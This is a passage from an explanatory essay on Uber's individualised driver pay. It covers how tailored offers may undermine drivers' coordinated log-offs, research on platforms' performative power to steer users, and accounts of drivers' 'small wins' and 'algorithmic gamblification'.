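Individual offers could make it harder for drivers to act together. When drivers at Reagan National logged off, they could all watch the same surge figure rise. If each driver gets a different offer, one who sees £9 after a log-off can't easily tell whether the offer would otherwise have been £7 or £11. A shared minimum like #DeclineNow's $7 is also harder to enforce if the company can find out which drivers accept less and send them the low offers.

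The British study did not test this. It found slightly higher acceptance rates among the drivers whose pay held up, but that could be because Uber favours drivers who accept more trips, or because drivers with better offers have less reason to refuse. One driver in the workshops described rejecting two trips, getting no more offers, and wondering whether the system was ignoring them. That suspicion can discourage drivers from refusing trips even if it is wrong.

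There are also reasons to expect coordination to survive. Drivers still become scarce when they log off together, and if scarcity raises offers on average, they can discover this by comparing the offers they receive. Under the fixed commission, drivers shared in every fare increase, but now a passenger may pay more while the driver earns less, which gives the two a common grievance. The 258 drivers who pooled their records were also acting together, though to obtain information rather than change a price.

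This evidence doesn't show that Uber introduced individual pay to divide its drivers. A company might vary pay to reduce cancellations, or to compensate drivers for poor destinations, as Yu and Ma recommend. The same system can also let the company keep more of an expensive fare. The records show what happened to pay, and the chief executive's remark shows that Uber meant to tailor offers to individuals, but neither shows how much weight Uber gave to each of these aims.

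### Learning and steering

A company that tailors offers can learn what drivers will accept, or it can steer them by using the offers to change what they accept. *Performative Power* (2022) measures how much a company could steer people. It compares people's data under the current algorithm with what their data would be under each alternative the company could use, and averages the change across all participants. The company's performative power is the largest of these averages.

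If a different pay rule would lead half of the drivers to work two more hours a week and not affect the rest, the average change is one hour. The company's power over working hours is then at least one hour a week, and more if another rule would have a bigger effect.

On one website, moving an advert from the second position on a page to the first brought in 0.0048 more clicks per display (about five per thousand), an increase of 21%. The extra clicks came from steering, since the website learned nothing more about its visitors. The outage that hid Uber's heatmap from some drivers gives a comparable measure of how much the company influences where they go.

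When a company has little performative power, it can't do much better than fit a good model to the data it observes. The paper finds that competition and outside options reduce this power. A driver who depends on Uber has more reason to adapt to whatever it rewards than a driver with three apps open, who can ignore a poor offer from one of them.

Steering also makes learning harder. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that tests a route-planning model on selected users in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. The test users follow its routes, which changes the traffic data on which the company retrains the model. In the worst case, the predictions come true among the test users but prove false once everyone else reacts to them. A trial of a new pay rule in one city could mislead a platform in the same way, for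 instance if the higher pay drew in drivers from nearby towns who would not move if pay rose everywhere.

Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large the resulting errors can be. These limits depend partly on the share of test users who change their behaviour, which the company can observe. When the researchers applied their results to German employment records, the limits became looser as the predictions sent more people to job training. The limits describe the worst case, so the actual errors may be much smaller, but the more a company uses its model to change people, the less sure it can be of the conclusions it draws from its data.

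### Small wins

A platform may have less reason to stop gaming than its public statements suggest. Lindsey Cameron's *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024) draws on seven years of research on ride-hailing drivers. Some drivers followed the app's suggestions and others manipulated the information they gave it. Cameron argues that both groups made frequent small choices, felt skilful when these worked, and so put more effort into work whose basic terms they did not control. The argument builds on Michael Burawoy's 1979 study of a Chicago factory, where machine operators made a game of meeting their production targets and worked harder as a result.

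On this view, a driver who turns down a $6 trip and gets one for $11 has beaten the app and is more likely to keep driving. That would help explain why companies allow refusals and punish only some kinds of gaming. But long-term fieldwork is better at showing how drivers understand their work than what keeps them in it. If small wins keep drivers working, those who lose the chance to pick trips should work fewer hours even when their pay stays the same, and platforms have the records to check this.

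The law professor Veena Dubal takes a less favourable view of unpredictable pay. She calls it "algorithmic gamblification" because workers keep taking chances on terms that the company sets and can change. On this view, a win would keep drivers working much as it keeps gamblers playing, even if the win had nothing to do with skill.

Drivers may also stay because they need the money. One driver told Binns and colleagues that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". The researchers also cite a survey in which British platform workers strongly supported more labour rights and representation, so workers who enjoy beating the app evidently can still want different terms.
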